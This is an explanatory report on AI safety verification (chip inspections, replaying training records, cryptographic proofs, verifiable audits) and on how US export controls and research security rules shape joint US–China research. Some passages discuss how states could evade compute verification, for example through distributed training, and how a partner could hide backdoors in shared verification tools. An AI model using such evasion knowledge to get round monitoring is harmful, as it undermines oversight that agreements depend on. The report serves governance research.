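# International research on AI safety verification under export controls and research security rules

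## AI safety verification and the rules on research with foreign partners

AI safety verification is research into ways of checking claims about AI systems and the computers that run them, so that parties who distrust each other can still rely on an agreement. A government might promise not to train AI models above a certain size, or to test whether a powerful model helps people build weapons before releasing it, but its rivals have reason to doubt such promises. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem familiar from arms control, in which a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot tell whether others are doing the same, because limiting only its own could leave it at a disadvantage.

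The United States and China would most need to trust such checks, and a check that both accept may need researchers from both countries. Since 2018 the US government in particular has tightened the rules on research with foreign partners. Legislators and agencies wrote most of these rules with espionage and military technology in mind, but the rules also apply to a university group that wants to test a verification tool with a Chinese colleague.

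### What verification means

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader sense, in which verification lets someone certify a statement about an AI system or related resources, such as a data centre's location and equipment. The broader sense is more useful, so verification here means checking whether a claim about an AI system, a training run or a data centre is true, including claims that a state makes under an international agreement.

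During training, computers adjust a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A large training run can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. A developer might declare a run by stating its code, its data, the number of chips and the number of days. In one approach that Scher and Thiergart describe, the data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. A verifier picks parts of the declared work and reruns them in a second data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code or the data. If the results match, the verifier adds up the chip time that the confirmed work explains and checks how much is left unexplained.

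For example, a hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips has a million chip-days available over 100 days. If confirmed work accounts for 950,000 of them, the centre cannot by itself have hosted a forbidden training run that needs 200,000. But four such centres, each with 50,000 unexplained chip-days, could have hosted it together. Scher and Thiergart count this kind of distributed training among the main obstacles to verification.

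The method also covers only declared compute (the calculation used to train or run AI systems, or the chips that supply it). Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks, confirming that declared uses are what the developer claims and establishing that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence. One relies on security features inside the chips, another on taps on the network between chips, and a third on external sensors that record data such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

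The layers that depend on people could start soonest, but it is unclear how well they would detect determined cheating. The chip and sensor layers might provide stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expected states to find ways round them until engineers had made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of development, although inspectors with physical access to data centres could often substitute for the missing technology. Verification is still largely a research subject, so rules on research matter a great deal to it.

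Evaluating a model differs from verifying a claim about it. An evaluator tries to learn something not yet established about a model, for instance by questioning it to see whether it can help someone make a pathogen, while a verifier confirms or refutes a specific statement. Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the difference with training data. Working out what data went into a model is assessment, while checking whether the developer trained a given model on a given dataset is verification. An evaluation may itself need verification when one country shows the results to another, because the second country wants proof that the tester examined the real model. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the code and weights under test are the ones in use, although this check does not show whether the test was a good one.

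Formal verification is an older and narrower term from computer science. An engineer writes a specification and proves mathematically that a program meets it, for instance that the program never reads memory outside its allotted space. Bucknall and colleagues include such proofs in their wider notion of verification, though in 2025 they judged the methods inadequate for language models and complex AI agents. Even a perfect proof about a program cannot show whether that program is the one that ran in a particular building last month, which a treaty partner would want to know.

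### Why rivals might build the tools together

If one country builds a verification tool alone, the other has to install equipment that its rival designed. A network tap might copy the traffic it is supposed to check, or the software might contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets its maker feign compliance. Bucknall and colleagues argue that joint development could increase mutual trust in the finished tool and make states more likely to use it. They favor starting the cooperation at the lowest possible layer of the hardware and software the tool depends on, because even trustworthy software provides little assurance if it runs on a chip that can't be trusted.

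A more mundane reason to develop a method jointly is that the two sides may use different equipment. A method that works only on one manufacturer's chips is of little use if the other side's data centres use different ones. Partners who work together can test the method on both sets of machines from the start, which Bucknall and colleagues expect to reduce the changes each side must make later. They also cite a precedent, the 1988 joint experiment on nuclear verification by the United States and the Soviet Union.

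These are reasons to expect a benefit, but nobody has measured its size. Open publication might achieve much of it more easily. A design that anyone can read, with rewards for finding flaws, could earn trust without any joint papers. Bucknall and colleagues themselves recommend this kind of openness to protect against a partner inserting a backdoor into the shared tool. It works less well for hardware, because publishing a chip design does not prove that the installed chip matches it. Baker and colleagues list checking that match among the open problems.

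Scher and Thiergart concede that the United States might not need international cooperation if strict chip controls and tight security around model weights preserved its lead. It could then govern the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least in the short term. On that view, little is lost when a rule blocks joint research. Yaqi Li disagrees in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus prize essay, arguing that the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a strong, cheap model in January 2025 confirmed that neither country can keep a lasting monopoly. One release is weak evidence for so general a conclusion. Still, verification tools take years to build, so a country that relied on a permanent lead would be unprepared if it lost that lead.

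Partners in joint research may learn each other's secrets or help a rival improve its AI. But Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of safety research and found that verification and shared protocols were less challenging for rivals to work on together than shared infrastructure or model evaluations.

### Collaboration and coordination

Bucknall and colleagues use "collaboration" when parties pursue a shared goal together, and "coordination" when parties recognise shared views, or agree on a goal and then work towards it separately. "Cooperation" covers both. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the EU affirmed common intentions about AI but did not undertake a joint task. The US and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they ran a joint testing exercise.

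Suppose a US, a Chinese and a Singaporean university want to test a method for checking a declared AI training run, a hypothetical case called the example project here. They could collaborate by sharing code, trying the method on one another's machines and publishing a single paper. Or they could coordinate, agreeing only on what a successful test would look like before each builds and tests its own version. Coordination usually carries less legal risk because the partners exchange less money and technology. It also loses part of the benefit, because no partner has watched the others build the versions it must later trust.

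Li argues that policy cooperation between the two governments has broken down while research cooperation on AI governance has intensified. The essay's evidence is mostly expert dialogues, consensus statements, some jointly produced policy research and a bilateral glossary of AI terms. Much of this activity is closer to coordination, and it includes no jointly built verification tool.

### Three kinds of restriction

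An export control is a law requiring a licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge pass to foreign countries or persons. It binds the exporter, which can be a company that ships chips, a university that emails a controlled file to a foreign partner, or a traveller who carries that file abroad on a laptop. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the same laboratory also counts as an export (a "deemed export"), even though nothing leaves the country. The fundamental research exclusion exempts research intended for open publication from most export controls, and this covers much academic work. Baker and colleagues suggest that verification could one day loosen these controls, because a government able to check how buyers use exported chips might no longer need to ban sales to whole countries.

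Research security rules are meant to stop foreign governments from exploiting open research. In the United States, most are conditions of public funding and apply to whoever accepts it. Some apply to individual researchers. Lead investigators on recent awards from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large US funder of basic research, must certify every year that they take part in no "malign foreign talent recruitment program", according to Marshall University's *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements*. Other rules apply to the university, so a scientist who meets every personal condition still depends on what the rest of the university has done. Under NSF's *Important Notice*, an institution that receives NSF money directly must report each year any current support of $50,000 or more from sources associated with a "foreign country of concern".

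Export controls and research security rules both use restricted-party lists, which are government lists of organisations with which the law or a funder limits trade, funding or research. They include the Commerce Department's Entity List and the Pentagon's Section 1286 list, which names foreign institutions of concern in research. The compliance office at the University of California, San Francisco warns researchers that the lists rest on different laws and carry different legal restrictions, and that a federal funder may add its own limits. A researcher might therefore be able to lawfully coauthor an unfunded paper with a Chinese university but be barred from partnering with it on a federal grant.

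Political control of funding determines whether research gets any money. It binds the funding agency first and affects researchers when the agency rejects a proposal or cancels an award. The most sweeping current example is a rule that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed on 29 May 2026. It would give political appointees power to approve grants and let agencies end active ones at any time based on their priorities, according to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (Van Deelen, 2026). *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the rule would also bar the use of award money for collaborations with a wide range of countries. The rule is not in force, because a spending law blocks OMB from completing it until 11 December, according to *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (Nonprofit Brief, 2026).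 This kind of control does not apply to private money. For example, two foundations pay for the AI dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which China Focus considers the most durable channel between US and Chinese experts.

### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

- **August 2018:** Section 1286 of the US defence act for fiscal 2019 becomes law.
- **November 2018:** The US Justice Department launches its China Initiative against economic espionage.
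- **October 2019:** The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI begins.
- **January 2021:** A presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, sets research security policy for federally funded work.
- **February 2022:** The Justice Department ends the China Initiative.
- **October 2022:** The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- **October 2023:** The International Dialogues on AI Safety hold their first meeting.
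- **May 2024:** US and Chinese officials meet in Geneva to discuss AI.
- **December 2024:** The defence act for fiscal 2025 adds a bar on Pentagon funding for some university collaborations.
- **June 2025:** The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- **December 2025:** The international network of AI safety institutes drops "safety" from its name.
- **December 2025:** Congress omits the SAFE Research Act from the annual defence act, as AIP reports.
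- **March 2026:** Researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum meet Chinese scholars at Fudan University.
- **19 May 2026:** A House member introduces the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026).
- **29 May 2026:** OMB proposes its grants rule.
- **8 July 2026:** NSF announces a planned ban on collaboration with listed organisations.
- **2 September 2026:** The spending law that blocks the OMB rule takes effect.
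- **19 October 2026:** The Pentagon announces the results of its university research audits.
- **28 October 2026:** NSF publishes a revised draft of its grant rules.
- **27 November 2026:** Public comment on the NSF draft closes.
- **6 December 2026:** The NSF ban is still a proposal, and the block on the OMB rule has five days to run.

### Forbidden, discouraged or open

According to AAU, an association of US research universities, the defence act for fiscal 2025 prohibits Pentagon money for universities that conduct fundamental research with institutions on the Section 1286 list. If the Chinese partner in the example project is on that list, the US partner would risk losing its Pentagon funding, however harmless the research.

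The Pentagon is enforcing its policies. It ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funds, according to *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026). More than 80 collaborations ended after the Pentagon's audits, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP that welcomed the result. Some of these collaborations may not have violated any rule, since a university at risk of losing funds may also end ties that are allowed.

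NSF has proposed banning collaborations with listed organisations, but the ban is not yet binding. The agency used to weigh the risks of individual projects, and two years earlier its research security chief had warned against being "fixated on achieving zero risk", according to *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (Mervis, 2026). NSF's letter of July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, concluded that reducing the risk was no longer sufficient where a listed organisation took part. China's state-run Science and Technology Daily attacked the plan in *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026). By December it was a "watered-down" proposal that research organisations were still contesting, according to *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026). The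 law firm Steptoe has already advised every NSF recipient to review its partnerships. Its *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks* cites possible liability under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government. That advice alone could well lead a cautious university to drop a Chinese partner.

Other limits may exist only in what officials tell individual scientists, who have little reason to challenge them. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration*, relays accounts that the National Institutes of Health told grant holders to ask permission before publishing with anyone at a foreign institution. NASA reportedly told some grant holders that papers with coauthors in China might break its rules.

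Researchers can still do a good deal with foreign partners. FASEB (2026), a federation of US biology societies, notes that NSF's revised draft keeps the protection for international conferences and exchanges that share scientific information openly. The three universities of the example project could probably meet in Singapore, agree on a test and publish separate results. Whether they could share unpublished code, run it on one another's chips or pay for any of it with a federal grant is less clear, and depends on the technology, the funder and the partner's place on a list. Each step has to be classed as forbidden by a rule, lawful but avoided by scientists and universities, or free to go ahead.

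## What partners must share to develop verification methods together

Partners can develop some verification methods by sharing only mathematics and code, but others require chip designs or access to a working data centre. Partners usually need to share less during development than they would under a treaty. Treaty inspectors have to examine the real chips and models, while researchers can often use substitutes, such as a university's own computers or a small model they trained on public text.

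### Counting chips and inspecting sites

The simplest check is whether a country's AI chips are where it says they are. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include verification mechanisms on the chips themselves.

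In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that inspectors examine a random sample of chips rather than every chip. For each one, the inspector would compare the serial number with a register, read a log of the chip's activity and look for signs of tampering. An owner who does not want foreign inspectors in the building could send the sampled chips to a neutral site instead.

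Shavit estimated that about 232,000 such inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a very large training run (about 10<sup>25</sup> calculations) anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit assumed there were ten million chips worldwide, and the number of inspections needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips.

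Without the activity logs, counting chips reveals little about what they are doing. A nuclear inspector can measure uranium enrichment, and low enrichment points to civilian use. As *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, an inspector at an AI data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

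To develop an inspection routine, partners must agree on procedures and on the format of the chip register, and they can do both in public. They also need a data centre to practise in, which creates a risk for the host because visitors may learn which hardware it has installed and how it protects the building. A campus computing cluster would be enough for a first trial, and it holds fewer secrets than a commercial site.

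Remote checks can reveal less. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one in which trusted servers at known places send a chip a message and time the reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The paper rates this method as novel but not invasive, and a live video tour directed by an auditor as more established but relatively invasive. It also suggests using such methods to enforce US export controls, as a trial, before any treaty needs them. That would provide practical experience, but China may be slow to accept a tool as neutral if the United States first used it to police Chinese buyers.

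### Mechanisms in and around the chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor that could record what the chip does. This "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can observe the data and instructions that pass in either direction. It signs statements about the chip's work with a secret key, which the device erases if anyone tries to open the enclosure. The processors on many chips could combine their records into a single statement, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without disclosing the exact number.

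Petrie and colleagues argue that all parties could trust such a device only if its design were fully open source and they could monitor its supply chain. The partners would therefore publish the design of the guarantee processor. Sharing information about the AI chip beside it would be harder. To connect the two, engineers need to know how the AI chip stores and moves data, and its manufacturer may regard those details as trade secrets. Bucknall and colleagues warn that states may also consider them too sensitive to show a rival, although some proposed mechanisms do not depend on the specification of a particular chip.

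Joint testing may also uncover a security flaw in a chip that both countries already use, so that each partner knows of a weakness in the other's data centres. Partners therefore have a practical reason to start with prototypes and to agree beforehand on who will learn of any flaw. Such testing is needed because trusted hardware has weaknesses. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking training done by someone else, calls hardware attestation (a chip's signed report on its own state) "an important but incomplete trust boundary".

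Partners need to disclose less to develop verification equipment that sits outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link that connects a data centre to the outside world. The method does not require a processor that both sides trust, and partners could probably develop it without seeing the inside of each other's chips.

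Researchers must be able to predict how much power a given job draws on a given cluster before they can use power sensors to judge whether a data centre's electricity use fits its declared work. Baker and colleagues list this prediction as an open problem. Partners could collect the measurements it requires by running the same public test program on their different machines and exchanging the readings.

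### Checks of training records

Chip counts and power readings can't confirm which model a developer trained or on what data. Shavit proposed checking this with a transcript of the training run, kept by the developer. The transcript contains the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and a series of checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights at one moment, usually saved with the optimizer state, the running figures that the training program uses to calculate its next adjustment to the weights.

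The chips' built-in software keeps a separate record by computing a hash of the weights in memory at random moments. A hash is a short code that other data would almost never produce. The verifier must then check that the transcript leads to the weights whose hashes the chips recorded. To do this, the verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next one and compares the result with the developer's copy.

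Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, and the result would still not match exactly, because small differences between machines accumulate even when the settings and data are the same. But *SciCheck* (2026) explains that a few steps from a fixed starting point with fixed data are reproducible except for small rounding differences. *OVIG* adds that exact, bit-for-bit repetition is difficult on systems optimised for speed, and that the techniques for achieving it can raise costs or alter the training environment. So the verifier has to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

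Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a working system of this type. It takes a fingerprint of the model and the data at every update, links the fingerprints in a signed chain and replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. The system almost always detected added, removed and substituted training data in the amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient to corrupt a model. In a test with 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

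These results show that researchers can develop such a check on small models, at the scale of a university laboratory, but not that it would work between states. Liu and Sharma designed the system to make machine learning papers more trustworthy, and they measured its overhead on one or two chips, whereas a leading developer uses thousands. The fast version also assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the program that signs the record, which is a strong assumption when the trainer is a government. Shavit had warned that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than one of 20%.

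Cryptography offers a way to check training without repeating it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the public information includes the model's architecture, the training objective and a commitment to the weights, which is a fingerprint that keeps the weights secret but prevents the developer from substituting others later. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies a similar approach to further training of an existing model, publishing fingerprints of the dataset and the starting model along with the proof and the scripts for checking it.

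Partners could develop these proofs almost entirely in the open, since they consist of mathematics and software. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the proofs don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. *OVIG* also describes current proof systems as computationally demanding and difficult to use for routine training of large models, so repeating random segments of training is the more practical subject for a joint project today.

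### The example project in numbers

Suppose the three universities in the example project choose this method and train a model with 100 million weights on public text. The US university writes the recording software, the Chinese university adapts it to Chinese-made chips, and the university in Singapore acts as the verifier. The run has a million updates, with a checkpoint after every 100, so the record has 10,000 segments. Before the verifier picks any segments, the trainer publishes hashes of the whole record so that any later change can be detected.

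Let *f* be the fraction of segments that are false, meaning that the declared steps do not produce the declared result. A segment drawn at random is genuine with probability 1 − *f*. If the verifier draws *k* segments independently, all of them are genuine with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If 1% of the record is false and the verifier draws 300 segments, the chance of missing every false segment is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 0.05, so the verifier finds at least one about 95% of the time. If 10% of the record is false, 29 draws are enough for the same confidence. If 0.1% is false, the verifier needs 2,995 draws.

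The formula does not depend on the length of the run, so the share of the record that must be checked falls as the run grows. Three hundred segments are 3% of this record but would be 0.03% of one a hundred times as long. Shavit's formula for chip inspections has the same form, with *f* replaced by the chance that a sampled chip holds evidence of a forbidden run.

How accurate a record must be depends on the agreement. A record that is 99% accurate is probably good enough to verify a limit on total compute, but if the agreement forbids certain training data, the remaining 1% could contain the violation.

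The calculation assumes that the draws are independent and random, that the trainer cannot predict them, and that recomputation is reliable, so that every false segment fails and every genuine one passes. If the verifier recognises only 80% of the false segments it draws, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 91%, which is tolerable. Wrongly failing genuine segments does more harm. If one genuine segment in a thousand fails because two kinds of chip round numbers differently, an honest trainer has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 draws, and under a treaty each failure could become an accusation of cheating.

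Most of the project's work would therefore go into setting the tolerance. The partners need to know how far genuine results differ between US and Chinese chips, which they can't calculate from the formula and can only learn by running the same segments on both.

The materials differ greatly in sensitivity, regardless of how export law treats each one. The formula is textbook probability, which anyone may publish. The toy model has little commercial or military value, so the partners could share its code, data and checkpoints. One checkpoint is 1.2 gigabytes, small enough for a memory stick, if each number takes four bytes and the optimizer stores two additional numbers per weight.

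By the same arithmetic, a model with a trillion weights would need 12 terabytes per checkpoint. The main obstacle to sharing checkpoints, though, is that each one contains the weights, which are enough to run the model. With the optimizer state, the recipient could also continue its training. A single checkpoint from late in the run would give away almost the entire product, so a leading developer could not give its checkpoints to a foreign university.

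Shavit proposes a data centre that both sides trust, a "trusted cluster" with no outside connection. The developer first hands over only hashes of the transcript. It later loads the transcript itself into the cluster, where the verifier's program checks it against the hashes, reruns the segments and reports whether they passed. Arms control researchers have worked on a similar idea, devices that give only a yes-or-no answer about a warhead.

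The three universities could build a small trusted cluster around their toy model, but it would not show them how the method performs on a training run with thousands of chips. To test that, developers in each country could run the published software on their own models and report the overhead and the rate of false alarms. The developers would not share any weights, so the partners would have to take those reports partly on trust.

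### Verifiable audits

An audit examines a finished model, for instance to see how much it could help with a cyberattack. A verifiable audit also lets an outsider confirm that the auditor tested the right model and reported its score accurately.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both parties have approved. The owner loads the weights, the auditor loads the test questions, and neither can read what the other put in. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Zero-knowledge proofs could serve part of the same purpose. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced a given output, and proofs that a checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. The computation needed for the second kind does not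 increase with the number of training steps.

An audit can also cover a developer's code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes that an AI system read the code and report only findings relevant to compliance, so that human inspectors see nothing else. Inspectors would still need a way to confirm that every required review happens and that the AI system is competent and resistant to manipulation.

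Partners can develop the sealed environment with an open model and harmless questions. Auditing something that matters for security is harder, because a good test of hacking ability contains knowledge about hacking. The partners could develop only the environment together and let each country write its own tests. Bucknall and colleagues cite early prototypes in which the test data stayed private. But a country that cannot see the other's questions needs another way to judge whether the test was good.

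### Four risks of joint work

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of AI safety research with a rival. It might advance AI capabilities everywhere, and it might improve the rival's AI relative to one's own. It could expose sensitive information about a country's other technology. It could also give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in a shared tool.

They assess these risks in four areas of research: verification, evaluations, protocols and infrastructure. Protocols are written procedures, such as a standard for reporting AI incidents. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety experiments. They favour verification and protocols, but do not conclude that rivals should avoid working together on evaluations or infrastructure.

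| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Improves the rival's position | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely if it confirms known facts | Avoidable in many cases | Possible, mainly about chips and data centres | Hidden backdoors |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal where both sides share the knowledge | Avoidable by choice of topic | Little, though states may steer standards in their favour |
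| Infrastructure | Possible, perhaps by a small amount | Possible, but partners might notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of shared computers, backdoors |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Possible through techniques that bring out a model's full ability | High for topics such as cyberattack | Low for shared test sets, higher for joint tests |

Verification methods do little to advance AI capabilities, mainly because they confirm claims that someone has already made. For example, a method for certifying how much compute a training run used does not make the next run better. Formal verification is a partial exception, since its mathematical analysis may reveal properties that the developers did not know about.

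Partners can also limit in advance what a check reveals. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Such a limit is harder to set for evaluations, because testers who want to measure the most a model can do have to find ways to improve its performance, and those methods can also improve the model in ordinary use. One of them, telling a model to "think step by step", later became part of the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

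Protocols seem the safest area, since they mostly consist of what both sides already know. They are also the most political, because states and companies tend to promote standards that suit their own interests, which may lower the scientific quality of the standards.

Experts made these ratings by judgement, without measuring how much any real project had leaked. The ratings also cover broad areas. "Verification" includes both repeating a toy model's training steps and jointly designing hardware for an advanced chip, and the hardware work could expose far more. The favourable rating best fits checks of training records.

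### Whether safety research helps a rival

RAND's January 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* is more sceptical. It addresses capability spillover, in which research meant to make AI systems safer also makes them more capable. The commentary supports contact with Chinese experts but argues that it is safer to avoid technical cooperation and discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting instead.

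Some safety techniques are directly useful for other purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. They can use this technique to make a model promote freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. Other safety work can be adapted for other uses. For example, a developer can turn a test of hacking ability into training material for hacking.

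Spillover can also happen by accident. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, has inspired more efficient model designs in a few cases. RAND notes that such designs would particularly help Chinese developers, who have limited access to advanced chips.

The commentary's broadest argument is that a more controllable AI system is also more useful to an army, just as "seatbelts and brakes" let a driver go faster. The United States faced a similar choice about whether to share permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It shared the technology with the Soviet Union but withheld it from Pakistan, because US policymakers feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same AI techniques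 themselves, but argues that even a lead of months could be important.

None of the commentary's examples of spillover is a method for checking an agreement, and its argument applies to some of these methods more than others. It is weak against checks of training records. A verifier who repeats 300 segments of training does not change the model, and a partner who learns the procedure does not learn how to train a better one. Some engineering knowledge could spill over, since a team that can record and replay its training steps efficiently can also find faults more easily. But Liu and Sharma built their system partly from published techniques and described it in a public paper, so a joint project would add little to what a rival can already read.

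Developing audits together carries more risk of giving a partner sensitive capabilities. A test of hacking ability is just as useful for training a model to hack when a proof accompanies the score. Joint work on chips also carries this risk, because engineers who adapt an advanced chip together may learn how to design one. So does work on tamper-proof enclosures, because any developer that has one can use it to protect model weights against theft.

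The seatbelt argument applies to verification only indirectly. Checking a model doesn't make it more reliable, so it gives an army no new reason to use the model. Verification could lead the United States to loosen its chip controls, as Baker and colleagues suggest, and China's AI would then improve. But the US government would have to choose to loosen them, and it could refuse even after the joint research had succeeded.

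Scher also raises the concern that some research could endanger the verification system. He cites decentralised training, which spreads a training run over many sites, and suggests that an agreement might have to restrict research on it. The same concern applies to the example project if its tests reveal a weakness, so the partners would want to agree beforehand whom to tell and when to publish.

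More recent proposals remain cautious about joint work. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that official talks between the two countries should be a modest exchange of technical best practices and should not include access to US models. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country does its own safety work.

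The example project could meet both conditions for most of its duration, since it needs no access to a leading US model and each university could write its own software. It could not measure the false alarm rate that way, because someone has to take a record made on one country's chips and recompute it on the other's.

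## Export controls on technology, software and data

A US university that sends a training record to China for recomputation is exporting it, but most exports need no licence. Whether this one needs a licence depends on what the university is sending, who will receive it, where it will go and what the recipient will do with it. The university must also check whether an exclusion takes the material out of the rules altogether.

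The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department controls weapons under separate rules. The bureau's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, part of the same defence act that contains Section 1286. Congress let the previous export law lapse in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force until the 2018 act gave them a permanent basis.

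### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the EAR to US-origin items anywhere in the world and to some foreign-made goods that contain controlled US parts or were made with specified US technology. This is why US law can apply to an AI chip designed in California, made in Taiwan and installed at a university in Singapore.

An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence. Each entry on the bureau's Commerce Control List has a code, and the letter in the code gives the type of item: A for equipment, D for software and E for technology, meaning the knowledge needed to develop, produce or use something. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 5D002 covers encryption software. Items that are subject to the EAR but not covered by an entry on the list fall into a residual class, EAR99, and exporters can send them to most recipients without a licence.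 A program that records training steps would probably belong in EAR99.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines a deemed export as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's own country. The University of Pittsburgh's staff guidance describes a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. Under *§ 734.15 Release*, technology can be released through a conversation or a look at equipment that reveals the technology inside. For example, a professor in the United States who explains a controlled chip design to a Chinese doctoral student has exported it to China.

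The deemed export rule covers human-readable source code but not machine-executable object code. According to the University of Pittsburgh, a foreign person in the United States does not need a licence to operate controlled equipment. A Chinese student in a US laboratory may therefore train a model on a chip that the laboratory could not ship to Beijing without a licence.

### The Entity List

Even for ordinary items, the need for a licence can depend on who receives them. The Entity List names organisations that the US government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy, and each entry sets out which items need a licence. For many of these organisations, every item subject to the EAR needs one, including EAR99 items. An ordinary program that can be sent to one Chinese university without a licence may therefore need one if it is sent to another.

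Listing does not forbid contact, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises that the list's licensing requirements do not apply to a collaboration limited to fundamental research, because the information it produces is not subject to the EAR. Research that involves exporting a controlled item to the listed partner may still need a licence. A university that treats the list as a ban on joint papers goes further than export law requires, though a funder's own limits may apply.

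It is less clear whether the restrictions cover companies that a listed organisation owns. The Affiliates Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published in September 2025, would automatically extend them to any entity at least half owned by listed organisations. The rule adds their shares together, so it would cover a laboratory company if one listed university owned 30% of it and another owned 20%. The bureau suspended the rule for one year that November. Until the suspension ends, the restrictions apply only to the listed organisation and parts of it that are not legally distinct, such as branches, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

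The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. A partner company that needs no licence today might need one in five weeks. The bureau made this change without seeking public comment, as the 2018 act allows, so a three-year project cannot count on its licence requirements staying the same.

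### Advanced chips

Destination and use matter most for AI chips. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it reinforced the controls a year later. Its stated aim was to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture those critical for military advantage.

The controls depend on a company's ownership as well as its location. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms already could not freely buy controlled AI chips when the Commerce Department issued new guidance in mid-2026. Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers regarded it as more of a clarification than a new restriction.

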